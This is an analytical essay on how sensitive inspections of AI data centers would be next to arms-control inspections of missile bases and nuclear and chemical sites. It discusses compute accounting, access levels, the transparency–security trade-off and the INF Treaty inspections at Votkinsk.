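# How sensitive AI data centers are to inspect, compared with nuclear and chemical weapons sites

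## What would an inspection of an AI data center check?

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to check that a state is keeping an agreement. Arms control has relied on such visits for decades. American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors counted treaty-limited missiles and warheads at missile bases. Visiting teams at nuclear test sites measured whether underground explosions stayed below an agreed size. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches for diversion of uranium to military use at enrichment plants, which concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes detecting diversion as central to the agency's safeguards work. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants to check that industry is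 not making weapons. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the number of these inspectors at about 100.

Researchers have proposed sending inspectors to AI data centers, which would be a new kind of inspection site, to enforce agreements on the development of advanced AI. These proposals face an old problem called the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also expose facts that weaken the host state (the state where the inspection takes place). How serious this problem is depends on what the inspectors would need to look at.

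### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses many specialized AI chips. The chips sit in servers mounted in racks, and a fast internal network connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on a single problem. Storage systems hold the data and the saved models. The site also has transformers and backup generators for power, and a cooling plant to remove heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type introduced in 2022.

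*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes the cluster (the computing equipment) from the data center (the building around it), since one building can hold several clusters. One company may operate the building while another owns the chips and a tenant rents them. Tenants in neighboring rows may be unrelated. Inspectors checking one tenant's work under an agreement would therefore enter a building where other tenants' work is also running.

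The chips run two main kinds of workload, training and inference. Training builds a model by running through an enormous body of data and adjusting the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, until its answers improve. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The same chips can do both, which causes much of the difficulty in checking them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, constantly exchanging results for months. Inference splits more easily into small, separate jobs.

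Engineers measure the size of a training run in operations, the individual multiplications and additions, which the literature abbreviates as FLOP. The sum is simple:

total operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed reached in practice × time

Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days if they ran at 40 percent of that speed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives about the same figure for training the most powerful systems of 2024.

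### The reference agreement

Proposals differ a good deal, so this section uses one as an example. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) outlines an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute (the amount of calculation performed) and submit it to monitoring. The agreement is meant to warn each country when the other starts a large run, and it does not cap the size or number of runs.

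National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access, a visit in which the host may cover or remove sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question.

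Daley does not specify a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty that would require approval and monitoring above 10²² operations and ban training above 10²⁴. The 10,000-chip cluster in the example would pass 10²⁴ in about three days. An inspector who visits once a year and sees only running servers cannot tell whether that happened months earlier. Inspectors therefore need to establish what the chips did in the past as well as confirm that they are there.

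A state that wanted to cheat could misreport a declared run, carry out an undeclared run on a declared cluster, or build a secret cluster. Baker and colleagues organize their framework around these three possibilities and add a fourth, in which the host honestly declares something the rules forbid.

### Six steps of access

The access that could catch such violations falls into six steps, from the least intrusive to the most.

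| Step | What the host opens | Compliance question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Location | The address and size of every large data center | Has the host declared every place where a run above the threshold could happen? |
| 2. Chip count | Halls, racks and serial numbers | Does the site hold the declared chips, with none added and none moved elsewhere? |
| 3. Power and use totals | Electricity readings and hours of chip use | Did the chips do more work than the declared jobs account for? |
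| 4. Network traffic | Samples of the data passing between chips | Were the chips working together on one large training run, and does the traffic fit the declared job? |
| 5. Workload checks | Records and saved stages of a run | Did the declared run take place as described, at the declared size? |
| 6. Code and weights | Training code, data and the model itself | Does the model have the properties that the agreement requires? |

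Satellites can do much of the work of locating data centers, without an inspector. They are part of a state's national technical means, the remote intelligence tools it uses without the host country's help. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. The main sign is cooling equipment. How much it matters if smaller sites are missed depends on the threshold. By the arithmetic above, a 1-megawatt site with 1,000 chips would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations and most of a year to reach 10²⁵.

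Public records reveal the locations of only some AI chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified held 15 percent of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so an intelligence agency would presumably find more. It is hard to say how many more, because a host could put a data center underground or pump its heat into a large body of water, two evasions that Wasil and colleagues list. If a state suspected a violation at a particular building, it could demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to investigate. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this right.

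Counting chips is the check most like what inspectors did at missile bases. Inspectors would walk the data center's halls and compare the serial numbers on the racks with the host's declaration. Baker and colleagues would extend the count into a chain of custody, checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, so that no one could move large numbers of them to a hidden site unnoticed. Inspectors could use the number of chips and the top speed of each to calculate the most the site can compute in a given time, but they could not tell from the count how heavily the chips were used.

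Inspectors could use power readings to estimate how many operations a data center has run. A busy chip draws more current than an idle one, so total electricity gives a rough figure for total operations, although Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse readings may catch only large violations. Baker and colleagues describe a finer method that they call compute accounting. The verifier adds up the declared jobs, then checks whether any ran slower than they should have or whether chips drew more power than the jobs required, either of which could indicate undeclared work. There is still little experimental evidence for such methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements from one Nvidia H200 NVL, so it is unclear whether the approach would work across thousands of chips with a host trying to fool the sensors.

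Total electricity use also doesn't show whether a busy hall is training a new model or serving an old one to millions of users. Network traffic should help distinguish the two, because chips that train together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate requests. Taps, which copy passing data, could log a random sample of the traffic between servers, and analysts could compare it with what the declared job should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway device that would capture such traffic. It does not address whether the declared work obeys the rules.

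A workload check directly tests whether the host ran what it declared. The host supplies records of the run, including saved intermediate versions of the model, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments on a small cluster that both sides have secured. If the results approximately match the records, the run probably took place as declared. Baker and colleagues caution that a host might forge results it never computed, and that detecting this takes further tests. A cheating host could fake a small job to account for chip-hours it used on a large secret one.

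Examining code and weights involves much the same material, but inspectors would now look at its content. Wasil and colleagues envisage interviews at AI companies, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. Hardly any of this is necessary under the reference agreement, because inspectors need to establish only how large a run was and whether the host declared it, and neither depends on what the model can do. They would need more of it under a treaty that required tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Even under the reference agreement, inspectors might need to examine the weights to settle a dispute, for instance if a host split a large run into two smaller ones, each below the threshold, with the second continuing from where the first stopped. Comparing the weights would be a fairly direct way to show this. For routine monitoring, though, the demanding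 step is the workload check, which already passes saved versions of the model through a shared machine.

### What exists so far

Compute inspection under a treaty is still a proposal. As of late November 2026, there was no known public record of one state's inspectors testing these procedures at another state's data center.

A nuclear disarmament exercise gives some idea of what a trial would involve. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes an exercise the institute ran with partners in Switzerland. The organizers imagined a treaty that required states to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. They wrote an inspection protocol, arranged satellite images of the site and designed radiation measurements to confirm that the inspected items were not nuclear.

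The closest existing practice in AI is testing models. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These arrangements are voluntary, and none involves inspectors from a rival state entering a building.

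Diplomacy between Washington and Beijing has not reached the stage of inspections either. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which the two governments discussed in September but had not put into operation by mid-November. At their Shenzhen summit that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

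Judgments about technical readiness vary with the step of the inspection they concern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", which seems fair for walking a hall and counting racks. The same survey notes that the most demanding level of AI auditing, which adds destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on data center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an early comparison of the two fields, was optimistic on condition that states first prepare private, secure and affordable ways of checking hardware. That preparation is unfinished, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and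 colleagues (2026), still calls for further research and testing. Inspectors could begin by checking location and chip counts with existing methods, but most other checks depend on equipment still at the stage of designs and small experiments. Scher and colleagues concede that political will is also missing.

### Three meanings of "sensitive"

People who call a data center sensitive may mean how much harm a disclosure would do, how likely an inspection is to cause that disclosure, or how strongly the host objects. One of these can be high while another is low. Stealing a leading model's weights would do great harm because anyone with a copy can run the model, but an inspector who reads serial numbers off a rack doesn't get a copy. A rival will almost certainly learn the location of a large data center even without an inspection, but that knowledge is worth much less than the weights.

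A state's objections to an inspection do not always match how much the inspection would reveal. An adversary could use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the same danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Yet in early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered only three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Other disagreements contributed, but Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert and that each reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A refusal is therefore much better evidence of how strongly a state objected to an inspection than of what the inspectors would have learned.

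## Why do states refuse inspections even when they comply?

States that break an agreement have an obvious reason to keep inspectors out, but states with no violation to hide have also refused inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes these refusals to the transparency–security trade-off, which can arise at any kind of site. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) adds a theory of why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Both theories come from the study of weapons, but they are general enough to compare a missile base with a chemical plant or a data center.

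### A floor and a ceiling on access

Coe and Vaynman imagine two rival states bargaining over something they both want. One of them, the host, can secretly invest in new weapons. The other, the monitor, watches for this and can respond with sanctions, an arms buildup or an attack. Arming and responding are both expensive, so both states would do better with a deal in which the host stays unarmed in exchange for a larger share of what they are bargaining over.

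The game runs over many periods. In each period, the host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm. If an attempt succeeds, everyone knows at once. If it fails, the host has to try again, and the monitor may notice the attempt.

A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the monitor's chance of catching cheating must be high enough to deter the host. Under the security requirement, the monitor must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

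Sometimes national technical means are good enough that no inspectors are necessary. The host will then comply if the reward it risks losing, weighted by the chance of losing it, is at least as large as what it expects to gain by arming. Coe and Vaynman's condition for such a deal, with slightly simplified symbols, is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period.
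- λ is the chance that one attempt at arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that fails.
- S is the surplus, the amount the two sides together save by having a deal.
- G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than under punishment for cheating.
- k is the cost of one attempt.

If the discount factor is 0.9, the chance of success 0.3, the cost 0.2, the surplus 2 and the gain from arming 4, the right side is 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 − 0.2, or 0.88. The left side is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2, or 0.54 + 1.26τ. The two sides are equal when τ is about 0.27, so the monitor's satellites and spies must have at least about a 27 percent chance per period of detecting an attempt. If the gain from arming were 5, they would need about a 48 percent chance. These numbers are only illustrations, and Coe and Vaynman do not estimate real ones.

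If satellites and spies manage only 10 percent, the monitor needs inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the host was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitor would see the host start to arm and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by making one. Coe and Vaynman therefore think fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is so rare.

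Disclosure changes the result. A deal with inspectors has to satisfy a version of the first condition and also a second one:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what the monitor could expect from a conflict after inspecting the host. N is what the host could expect once it had the new weapons, and C is what it could expect with no deal and no new weapons. The right side is the total value the two states have to share, and the leading 1 stands for the current period, which they have already divided. In words, the monitor's best result from exploiting the inspections and the host's best result from expelling the inspectors and arming must not add up to more than that total.

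To continue the example, suppose the total is 10. Conflict without inspections is worth 5 to the monitor and 3 to the host, which leaves the surplus of 2. New weapons would raise the value of conflict to the host to 7. The condition for a deal becomes 4.58 + 0.9W ≤ 10, where W is the value of conflict to the monitor once it has inspected, so a deal is possible only while W stays below about 6. Now suppose that each extra percentage point of detection also teaches the inspectors enough to raise W by 0.1. W starts at 5 and reaches its limit when detection has risen from 10 percent to about 20 percent. A deal requires detection of at least 27 percent, so no level of access makes one possible.

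If each point raised W by only 0.02, and the host lost the same amount, a deal would work at any detection rate between about 40 and 61 percent. The minimum is higher than 27 percent because a monitor that would do better in a conflict also demands a better bargain, which leaves less to reward the host with.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that when there is no deal, the host in their model stays closed to inspection even though the monitor already knows it is arming. The host does this to protect its position in a possible conflict.

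Each increase in inspectors' access reveals more when a site also holds unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb's core, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are few and large, and production there is slow. Building the bomb itself is quick and small in scale, and a state could do it at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to see a great deal of unrelated military activity. A closed society also has more to lose from inspections than one whose newspapers already report on its economy and armed forces.

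Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes incidental disclosures from unavoidable ones. Better rules or equipment can reduce incidental disclosures, such as what an inspector notices on the way to the right building. Disclosure is unavoidable when the fact that proves compliance is itself sensitive, such as the location of a military base.

### Iraq, Britain and the superpowers

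Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings. For each, they ask how well the monitor could watch without help and whether officials at the time thought inspections would expose other secrets.

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, and senior US officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

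Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on Gregory Koblentz's *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018), argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections mainly to protect himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but searching them would also show how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programs, also ran his personal security.

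Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. A regime hiding banned weapons in its best-guarded places might have obstructed the same visits, so captured recordings are better evidence of Iraq's motive. In them, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The evidence is weaker for the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding most of its biological program. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, which is hard to accept. They note that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, settled the question at modest cost. But the group worked under a military occupation, and the US government wanted Saddam gone and might have kept trying to remove him even if inspectors had found no weapons.

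Between the world wars, Britain refused arms inspections because they would have revealed that it was weak. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any new one. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor. A factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France would not accept limits on these forces without inspections, because it needed to be sure that Germany remained inferior, but Britain would not accept the inspections.

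The British government's internal papers show why a state might refuse inspections even when it complies. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers feared that France would conclude that Britain could not keep its promise, under the Locarno treaty, to defend it against a German attack. These papers are better evidence of motive than a speech at a disarmament conference, because officials wrote them for each other. They don't fit the model perfectly, because in the model a state fears that the monitor will use what it learns against it in a conflict, whereas Britain feared losing France's confidence. American fears from the same period fit the model better, since US officials thought that inspections might show Japan too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

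Both superpowers understood early in the Cold War that inspections could expose their secrets. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA tried to work out which side would learn more from inspections, including incidental facts about the economy, training and the quality of weapons. It recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. Public positions were a less reliable guide to these concerns, because the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, knowing that Moscow would refuse and look bad.

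The Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which put none of its other military capabilities at risk, so it did not refuse all inspections on principle.

Coe and Vaynman then compare failed negotiations with later successes on similar weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at current levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that inspections of the relevant factories would not serve their own interests either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 needed no inspectors, because by then satellites could count missile silos and submarines. The negotiators chose to limit these launchers because satellites could not reliably count the missiles themselves.

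The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections anytime and anywhere. As a deal came closer, officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The final treaty allowed narrower access, and inspectors could use a sensor at the gate of a Soviet factory to distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without opening the canister.

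New equipment explains only part of the change, because Soviet leaders also revised their view of what they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose how weak and disorganized they were. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the old resistance had mostly been meant to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies." Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that Soviet leaders had come to see the trade-off as mild. Domestic politics could explain the decision just as well, with a reforming leadership defeating generals who had their own reasons for secrecy.

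### Why the technology matters

Vaynman and Volpe ask which features of a technology make the trade-off better or worse. They settle on two.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether civilian and military versions come from the same production process, whether states deploy them in visibly different ways, and how quickly a state can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, the monitor has to look more closely to detect a violation.

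Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread furthest. When integration is high, an inspector checking one item is likely to learn about others that use the same technology or are in the same place. An inspector at a civilian drone factory might learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, or see designs that would help a foreign competitor. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because a technology can be rare in one and common in the other.

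Combining the two features gives four zones:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement. Long-range missiles from 1970; space technology until 1970. | Modest prospects, because inspections reveal too much. Warships, aircraft, artillery, armored vehicles. | 
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, because violations are hard to detect. Nuclear and chemical technology; biotechnology until 1953; long-range rockets until 1970. | Worst prospects, the "dead zone." Space technology from 1970; biotechnology from 1953; cyber weapons; recent drones; motor vehicles. |

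To test the theory, they tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and found 24. They scored each one high or low on the two features and wrote case studies of how those features affected attempts at arms control. Some technologies changed zone over time, so the 24 technologies yield 29 episodes. They left out components such as microprocessors, so AI chips are not in the data, but they expect AI to fall in the dead zone.

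The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so from the 1950s American and British officials thought that only inspections could keep the two uses apart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments accepted those inspections because nuclear work is usually isolated from other activities, so inspectors visiting a reactor learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they raised no military concern beyond the civil nuclear program, and they saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

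Chemical technology is unusual in having few military uses but many commercial ones, and the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe's most detailed example is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s there were few satellites, and military ones looked and behaved differently from scientific ones. A 1966 US report concluded that a program to put bombs in orbit would be extremely difficult to hide. The Outer Space Treaty banned such bombs the following year without any inspections.

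In the 1970s both features changed. After the Apollo Moon landings, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, which required many kinds of rendezvous in orbit. A craft that could reach a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union feared that the American Space Shuttle could attack its satellites, while the United States suspected that Soviet space stations were hiding military research. Satellites also became much more widely used. Armed forces relied on them for navigation, surveillance and targeting, and businesses began to use them for shipping and surveying.

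The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle in the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but they could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because spacecraft built for other purposes could serve as weapons. It added that inspections close enough to help would reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

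Vaynman and Volpe argue persuasively that the first round of talks did not fail because relations between the two countries collapsed. They note that the talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same two governments had signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles, in June of that year. The 1984 report is weaker evidence, since an administration that wanted to keep its own anti-satellite options would also have had reason to call a ban unverifiable.

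### How far to trust the two theories

Vaynman and Volpe's scores rest on judgment. When the signs conflict on how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart, they decide which sign matters most, and a coder who knows how the negotiations ended may lean toward the score that fits the outcome. Their score for missiles changes in about 1970, suspiciously close to the start of successful talks, but they have evidence from the period for the change. A 1962 US intelligence estimate described Soviet space and military rockets as sharing boosters and launch sites, while in a 1971 estimate analysts could easily tell the two apart.

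Some of the predictions are also hard to disprove. Vaynman and Volpe predict only "modest" prospects for two of the four zones, which contain 22 of the 29 episodes, and either an agreement or a failure could fit that prediction. Their prediction for the dead zone is bolder, but that zone has only five episodes, and one of them produced the Biological Weapons Convention. They count the convention in their favor because it has serious verification problems. This is reasonable, but it means that states will sometimes sign an agreement they cannot check.

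Coe and Vaynman have even fewer cases. They note that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but one long and expensive rivalry can account for most of the total, so the figure doesn't measure how often the trade-off prevented a deal.

The two theories also disagree about why the 1964 freeze failed and SALT I succeeded, one of their main shared examples. Coe and Vaynman say the reason was that satellites improved. Vaynman and Volpe say the main change was in the missiles, which moved into underground silos that looked nothing like a civilian launch pad. They point out that the United States had already identified the major Soviet space-launch sites by 1962. Coe and Vaynman's appendix mentions a third possibility, that the Soviet Union opposed the freeze because it was behind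 and the freeze would have kept it there. All three conditions changed over the same few years, so comparing one failure with one success can't show which change made the difference.

Other scholars doubt that information was the main obstacle. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) criticizes work that assumes arms control has the single purpose of preventing war, and stresses that the United States favored limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should want to achieve it at the lowest cost. That is true, but the other side would have to agree to be inferior.

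*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) blames domestic politics, describing American policymakers who reject any outside constraint on national power and who deliberately eroded the expertise and political support that arms control needs. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. If they revealed nothing else, both governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring their most suspicious critics demanded. That would satisfy critics who fear cheating, but those who object to the limits themselves would oppose the treaty even if monitoring were perfect.

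Private records, such as the Admiralty's papers and the Iraqi recordings, are the best evidence for telling these motives apart. Coe and Vaynman found that records of internal discussions were much harder to get for the Soviet Union, whose refusals did much to shape Cold War arms control.

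## What could foreign inspectors learn at missile bases?

After long refusing inspections, the Soviet Union finally allowed them at missile bases and missile factories, so these sites provide the best record of what a rival learns from inspections. Three treaties gave inspectors access. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited the longer-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons.

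### What a missile base has to hide

Foreign inspectors could learn secrets about both the missiles and the base. The size and fuel of each stage help an opponent estimate a missile's range, and how the warheads are arranged on top helps it plan a defense. Inspectors could also learn how many missiles are ready to fire and how the guards protect them. A neighboring building may hold a weapon that the treaty does not limit.

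The movements of mobile launchers were probably the most dangerous thing to reveal. Unlike a missile in a fixed silo, a missile on a truck survives a surprise attack only if the attacker can't find it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the United States first wanted START to ban mobile long-range missiles because it would not be able to locate or target them in a war. Moscow refused to give them up, so the two sides needed a way to count these missiles that wouldn't help either side target them.

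Each side disclosed the locations of its bases, though it protected other secrets. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their missiles and updated it every six months, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). Inspectors then visited the bases to check the data.

### A visit under the INF Treaty

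Under the treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a team of at most ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport, where escorts from the host state checked that their equipment could be used only for the inspection. In the first round of visits, the team waited between four and 48 hours after landing before naming the base it wanted to see. The host then had nine hours to take the team there. On arrival, the escorts handed over a count of the treaty-limited items and a diagram of where they were. The inspectors had 24 hours at the base, plus up to eight more if the escorts agreed, and they could guard the exits and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

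The inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, a missile stage, a launcher or support equipment, but they could examine smaller ones only from outside. Even in a large building, they could not enter a room once the host had shown that the smallest banned item could not get into it, so an office with an ordinary door would normally stay closed. AI chips fit through any door, so rooms in a data center could not be ruled out as simply.

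The inspectors could measure a banned missile but not take it apart. They could hold a radiation detector to the canister of a permitted missile, but they could not open the canister at a base. They brought an instant camera, but only an escort could use it, and each side kept a copy of every picture.

These rules limited what the inspectors saw but did little to limit who heard about it. The protocol forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without permission, but that permission came from their own government, so a Soviet base commander had to assume that anything an American inspector noticed would reach Washington.

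In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American teams did more mainly because the Soviet Union had far more sites to visit. The federation also reports that the American total eventually reached 452 and that the US inspection agency escorted 270 foreign teams. The two countries together destroyed 2,692 missiles.

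### Living at the factory gate

The treaty also let each side permanently station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories. Joseph Harahan's official US history of the inspections describes both posts in chapters including *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* (Federation of American Scientists).

American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. Its factory had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Inspectors had to detect, inside a sealed canister, a 20-centimeter difference in the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in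 the SS-25.

The inspectors' compound at Votkinsk covered about two and a half acres and stood 50 yards from the factory's main exit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Most of the residents worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, which sent engineers, linguists and chefs. The inspectors watched the road and railway day and night and patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter, but they could not enter the factory. They could measure the canister inside any departing railcar big enough to carry a banned missile, and eight times a year they could pick a missile at random and have its canister opened. They had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave their compound, and an escort always went with them.

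The Soviet Union received a matching post at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States had no factory with the same problem as Votkinsk and opened Magna to inspectors for reciprocity. The site still made other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. Soviet inspectors watched every vehicle that left and used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check large cargo against the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across.

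The Hercules company trained all its employees in security before the inspectors came. General Lajoie, who headed the US inspection agency, told local reporters that escorts would make sure the inspectors "do what they have to, but no more," according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history.

Even so, the inspections at Votkinsk gave the United States a running count of SS-25 production, which the INF Treaty didn't limit. Each monthly report gave the number of vehicles declared to hold a missile at least as large and heavy as the banned SS-20, and in practice these missiles were SS-25s. A better rule could not have prevented this disclosure, because the inspectors had to check every large missile to know that none was an SS-20.

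### The X-ray dispute of 1990

Opening eight canisters a year might deter cheating, but the Americans wanted to check every missile. So they brought a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to image each railcar as a cable pulled it through. The inspectors only needed the length and diameter of the second stage, but an X-ray could show much more.

The two governments agreed on rules for CargoScan in December 1989, and the Americans declared it ready in February 1990. Soviet officials disagreed, raising concerns about data storage on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy of Harahan's history. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they wanted to keep the machine from photographing more of the missile than was needed to determine its dimensions. Justin Lifflander, one of the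 American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets worried the X-rays might reveal details of the design or affect the solid fuel.

On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused. The railcar sat in the American compound for eight days while diplomats argued. On March 9 Soviet officials said the missile would leave without a scan. The American commander objected and asked them to open the canister. Inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, which identified it as an SS-25.

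Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. In five days, the experts agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do everything the 1989 rules allowed. Scanning began before the end of March. According to Lifflander, the United States called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

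The Soviets would open the canister for inspectors to look inside with a flashlight, which shows only surfaces, but would not allow the X-ray. This suggests that the secret lay inside the stages, or in images that analysts could take away and study. Soviet officials may also have been stalling, but they probably did not want to keep the machine out altogether, since five days of technical talks changed their minds. The CargoScan dispute shows why a host would want an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret but shows the inspector only a limited result. Researchers have since worked on such equipment.

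### Counting warheads that both sides keep

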